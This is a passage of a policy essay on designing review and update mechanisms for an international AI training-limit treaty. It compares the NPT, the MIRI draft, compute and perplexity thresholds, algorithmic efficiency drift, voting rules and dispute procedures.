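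The differences between the NPT and an AI agreement matter more than the similarities for the design of a review. The NPT's central prohibition has not gone out of date since 1968, because what counts as a nuclear explosive has not changed. This is one reason a failed review conference does little immediate damage. A limit on AI training becomes less effective each time developers find a more efficient method, so a failed review would leave the treaty weaker even if every member complied.

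Private companies build the leading models and know the most about them. A government can report on its own nuclear arsenal if it chooses to, but it cannot report on a training run that a company has kept secret from it. An AI treaty would therefore need national laws that make companies disclose what the review has to assess.

Verification is also weaker for AI. The IAEA measures uranium and plutonium, which a state cannot copy. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies can make them. But someone can copy a finished model in hours, and Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to know what the chips are being used for.

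AI also has no equivalent of the NPT's 1967 cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states, but a treaty could create one by accident. The MIRI draft would let companies keep using models trained before the treaty but ban training new ones above the limit. American and Chinese companies would then own systems that no other country could legally match. This would be less unequal than the NPT, since people elsewhere can download some of these models or pay to use them, but other governments would probably raise the inequality at every review.

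Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. In their view, limits on the spread of AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of control, so governments should strengthen defences against misuse.

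Their argument is strong against a treaty that relies on counting chips for decades, but weaker against a temporary limit on the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. A treaty on defences or on reporting accidents would also go out of date, so it would still need reviews. The NPT comparison is most useful for questions about procedure, such as who can block a decision, and least useful for what inspectors can measure.

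### The yardstick

The 2005 conference lost most of its time because members had not settled which earlier commitments to review against. An AI treaty could state in its own text that every review covers the treaty, the technical limits in force and all decisions members have adopted since the last review. Members would then not need to negotiate an agenda. The drawback is that governments would be more cautious about adopting a decision if they had to answer for it at every later review. But they would at least argue over the commitment when they made it, instead of over an agenda five years later.

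The members would also need a way to measure AI. The main advantage of a limit on training operations is that inspectors can check it before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Recent disclosures show that the number of operations used to train an AI model can be a poor guide to its ability. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published company figures on 4 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records. A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models.

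Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion for national laws. He said Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported a Californian law on AI safety, but has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026 (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). California passed the law in September 2025, so Anthropic's advice changed by a factor of ten within about nine months.

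Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity could help developers compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure means better predictions. He proposes that developers commit to staying within certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI.

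Kaplan welcomed the data but doubted that a limit should be based on them. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figure therefore leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and its developers reward good results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149.

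Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to change how developers work, according to Lorica's summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it much harder to decide whether a company had changed its training method for good reasons or to worsen its score. The paper still supports a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, on the grounds that an imperfect standard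 that members can improve is better than none.

Their view makes sense for companies, which can change a voluntary standard in weeks, but it is riskier for a treaty whose members might need years to agree on a correction. OpenAI also measured perplexity on a private collection of its own code, while Anthropic used different data, so governments would first need a common test that no developer had seen.

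Anthropic would measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Together these measures describe the danger better than any single number, but governments could argue over each of them. A treaty could therefore use the number of operations as its legal limit, because inspectors can check it in advance, and use tests of finished models to decide when to change the limit. Similarly, the technical body in the MIRI draft can test new models to see whether the limits need revising.

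### How far a fixed limit drifts

Suppose that a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations and that developers become six times more efficient every year. The rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined many tests of AI models into a single scale. After one year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵. After five years, it would take about 1.3 × 10²², a 7,776-fold (6⁵) reduction.

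The treaty's limit would still be 10²⁶ operations, but a company that used all of it in the fifth year could train a model that would have taken almost 10³⁰ operations when the treaty began.

Small groups of chips would become a problem too. The MIRI draft lets owners keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At full speed, they would take about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only nine days to perform 1.3 × 10²². At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, the smaller run would take about 24 days.

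If the members adjust the limit at every successful review, the gap depends on how often they meet. One failed review doubles the time between adjustments, which squares the gap.

| Interval between reviews | Gain in efficiency by the next review | Gain if that review fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| 2 years | 36-fold | 1,296-fold |
| 3 years | 216-fold | 46,656-fold |
| 5 years | 7,776-fold | About 60 million-fold |

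The last figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether efficiency can keep rising at this rate for ten years. Even the current rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give a 243-fold change after five years. A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a rate ten times higher than the one in the example. A reader objected that the high figure depends on a few models whose developers used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

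A treaty that limits training might also slow the rate at which methods improve, because developers find better ones partly by running large experiments. The MIRI draft goes further and bans research that would make training more efficient. If the ban worked, the gap would grow much more slowly, but inspectors would find it far harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

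In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large computers. Another user replied that how bad the news is depends on how many operations the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply is reasonable, since Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all of them. Even if the reply is right, the members only gain time, because the number of operations required will keep falling.

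### How often to meet

The example is a strong reason not to copy the NPT's five-year interval. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they say even that may be too long. At a sixfold annual rate, the change over three years would be 216-fold.

Progress can also speed up between reviews. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that scores on tests of ability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about what the difference means. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, after which the best scores on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Members who set a limit in 2025 by projecting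 the past trend could have been wrong within months.

However, yearly conferences would have drawbacks. Ministers rarely attend annual meetings, small countries cannot send experts to all of them, and companies need some certainty about the rules before they spend billions on a data centre. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met in most years since 2002 without agreeing on inspections.

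The members could separate the technical work from the political. A technical body would estimate the gain in efficiency every few months and adjust the limits under a rule the members had agreed in advance. A political conference every two or three years would consider whether the rule still served its purpose. The adjustments would continue even if that conference failed.

### AI at the 2026 NPT conference

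The NPT's 2022 review conference ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2026 conference was the members' first chance to respond to the new generation of AI systems.

President Viet's first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. It also called for measures to reduce the risks that new technologies create for nuclear forces, such as interference with communications and command systems. It raised concern about the "entanglement" of nuclear and conventional forces, in which an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. According to the United Nations account of the conference, the last draft dropped all of this and kept only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

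The conference adopted no document, so not even that sentence was adopted. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the treaty's members failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Their next review conference is in 2031.

Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons should have been one of the easier subjects, because four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted the principle. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised it in a paper for the 2022 conference, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to it in November 2024. The United Nations account does not record who wanted the reference removed or why. Viet was also shortening the whole text, so the reference may have been cut without a serious dispute.

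This is only one case, and AI is a side issue for the NPT. A conference on an AI treaty would give the technology far more attention, but it would have its own main disputes, and delegations could easily treat a danger that appeared shortly before the meeting as a side issue. A technical body that could act between conferences would not have to wait for space in the final document.

### Who may update the technical limits

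The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change a training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. A thirty-day change can stop a dangerous project, but it cannot correct a limit that weakens every month.

Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as a protection because it keeps governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. But it makes the limits equally hard to tighten. As efficiency rises, an unchanged limit becomes looser in practice and provides less safety.

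The European Union has a faster way to update its own AI law. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission can change this figure to reflect better methods or hardware. The change needs no approving vote and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, extendable to six. The EU can do this because its members have already accepted common institutions and courts, which the United States and China have not.

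Governments have good reasons to be wary of giving experts such power. A lower limit could stop a project worth billions, and the expert who proposes it may come from a rival country. An overly cautious technical body could also block useful work in medicine or science. Finke warns that states may refuse to join if a council of experts can override their own judgement of the risks.

The members could limit the experts' power by fixing a range in the treaty. For example, the treaty could let the technical body lower the limit by up to a factor of ten each year, based on published tests, and require a political decision for any larger cut or any increase. The technical body could then keep up if the limit needed to fall sixfold in a year, but the members would have to act themselves if it needed to fall sixty-fold.

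### What applies if nobody agrees

When an NPT review fails, the existing obligations stay as they were. The same arrangement in an AI treaty would favour the states with the best researchers, because a fixed limit would restrict them less every year. Those states could weaken the treaty by blocking agreement at a review.

A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically, for example to a sixth of its previous level every year, unless the members decided otherwise. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the others, and blocking the conference would not help it. But if the estimate of efficiency turned out too high, the automatic cuts would soon restrict harmless work, and the states that favoured strict limits could refuse to correct the mistake. The leading states might not join a treaty on these terms. A schedule that needed renewal after four or five years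 would be easier for them to accept.

The treaty could also expire unless its members renewed it. Renewal would give dissatisfied members the kind of leverage that non-nuclear-weapon states had only once, in 1995. Finke likes the simplicity of a fixed term, since everyone knows when it ends. But he points out that companies expecting the treaty to lapse could prepare for a rapid start, and that lobbyists could organise around the date. Larsen and colleagues describe a similar danger with any pause. Researchers keep finding better methods that nobody is allowed to use, so progress could be very fast once the limit ends.

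Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for developing AI safely. Governments then don't have to settle those conditions at the start, when they know least about them. This also postpones the hardest negotiation until shortly before the treaty's most important deadline. He found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT, specifies conditions under which it would end.

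A member can also respond to a failed review by leaving. Finke proposes four months' notice, because builders have completed a large AI data centre in about that time and members might need to react to a rival outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its AI chips under supervision. A state determined to build a forbidden system seems unlikely to give up the chips it needs first. A longer notice period protects the remaining members but makes it harder for a cautious government to join.

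Automatic rules work only if no government can stop them indirectly. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings on trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the losing government cannot block a ruling by itself. But appointing appeal judges requires consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States did this until the appeal body stopped working in December 2019. A losing government can now keep a ruling from being adopted by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

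The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because its Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body by consensus. The United States or China could therefore keep the post empty, and nobody would then have clear authority to make emergency changes. A treaty could prevent this by keeping the previous head in office, or promoting a deputy, until the Council agreed on a successor. The technical body's budget would need similar protection.

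### Where to hear accusations

The disputes over Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026 suggest that an AI treaty should have a separate process for hearing accusations, one much faster than a review conference. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council.

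This would work for complaints about most countries but not about the United States or China. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site. Scher and colleagues say the Council follows the example of the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the board can decide by majority vote. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

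To make up for this, the draft would have the United States and China check on each other with their own intelligence agencies. It also permits "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against anyone with a dangerous project, even a state that never joined. A government that could not get a ruling from the Council would therefore have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone. The Council would review an attack only afterwards, and the attacker could veto any criticism.

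It would be safer for the technical body to establish the facts and for the members then to decide how to respond. The body would investigate and publish its findings without the accused government's permission, as chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria. Governments would worry that inspectors might reveal commercial or military secrets, and a published finding about a company's training run could be very valuable to its competitors. The body could report whether a run exceeded the limit without describing how the company carried it out.

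Another forum would not keep every accusation out of the review conference, as the American demands over Iran showed in 2026. An AI treaty could require the final document to list all findings since the last review in an annex, without members having to endorse them. The accused government would then have no wording to negotiate. It could still block other parts of the text in protest, so this rule would work best alongside limits that adjust without a final document.

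### A small council or every member

Scher and colleagues want few governments to be involved in decisions because a small group can act faster. The United States and China lead in AI, and no limit would achieve much without them. Two governments can meet within hours, whereas NPT members take three years to prepare a conference.

A small number of participants helps only if they want compatible things. In 2026 a dispute between two governments was enough to stop the NPT conference. A council of two rivals has no third member to propose a compromise or make a refusal embarrassing. It could fail over a subject unrelated to AI, such as trade or Taiwan.

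The other members would also have little reason to accept the arrangement. Non-nuclear-weapon states complain about the NPT, but each can speak at a review conference and block its final document. Under the MIRI draft, the other members would have neither a veto nor a vote, and the Council could amend their obligations without their consent. Several of them would be essential to the treaty because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most AI chips, and South Korea produces much of the memory those chips need. These governments could demand a seat on the Council in return for controlling exports.

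Giving every member a veto would repeat the NPT's difficulties. Members could instead divide decisions according to who has to carry them out. The states with the most computing capacity, perhaps five to ten, would set the training limits, since those limits would mainly restrict their own companies. All members would elect some of the technical body's leadership, receive its reports and review the treaty as a whole. Questions that affect both groups could require a majority of the leading AI states and a majority of the others, just as the Montreal Protocol's rules allow for separate majorities of richer and poorer countries.

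The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over their own training limits, but they have less reason to insist on one over publishing a report or choosing a conference date.

Companies would also need a defined role. They have the data and expertise, but they also have billions of dollars at stake in where the limit lies. A treaty could require them to give the technical body the number of operations and the test results for each large model, and let them comment publicly on its methods without a vote. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such figures voluntarily, but a review that depended on voluntary disclosure could lose its evidence when a company had something to hide.
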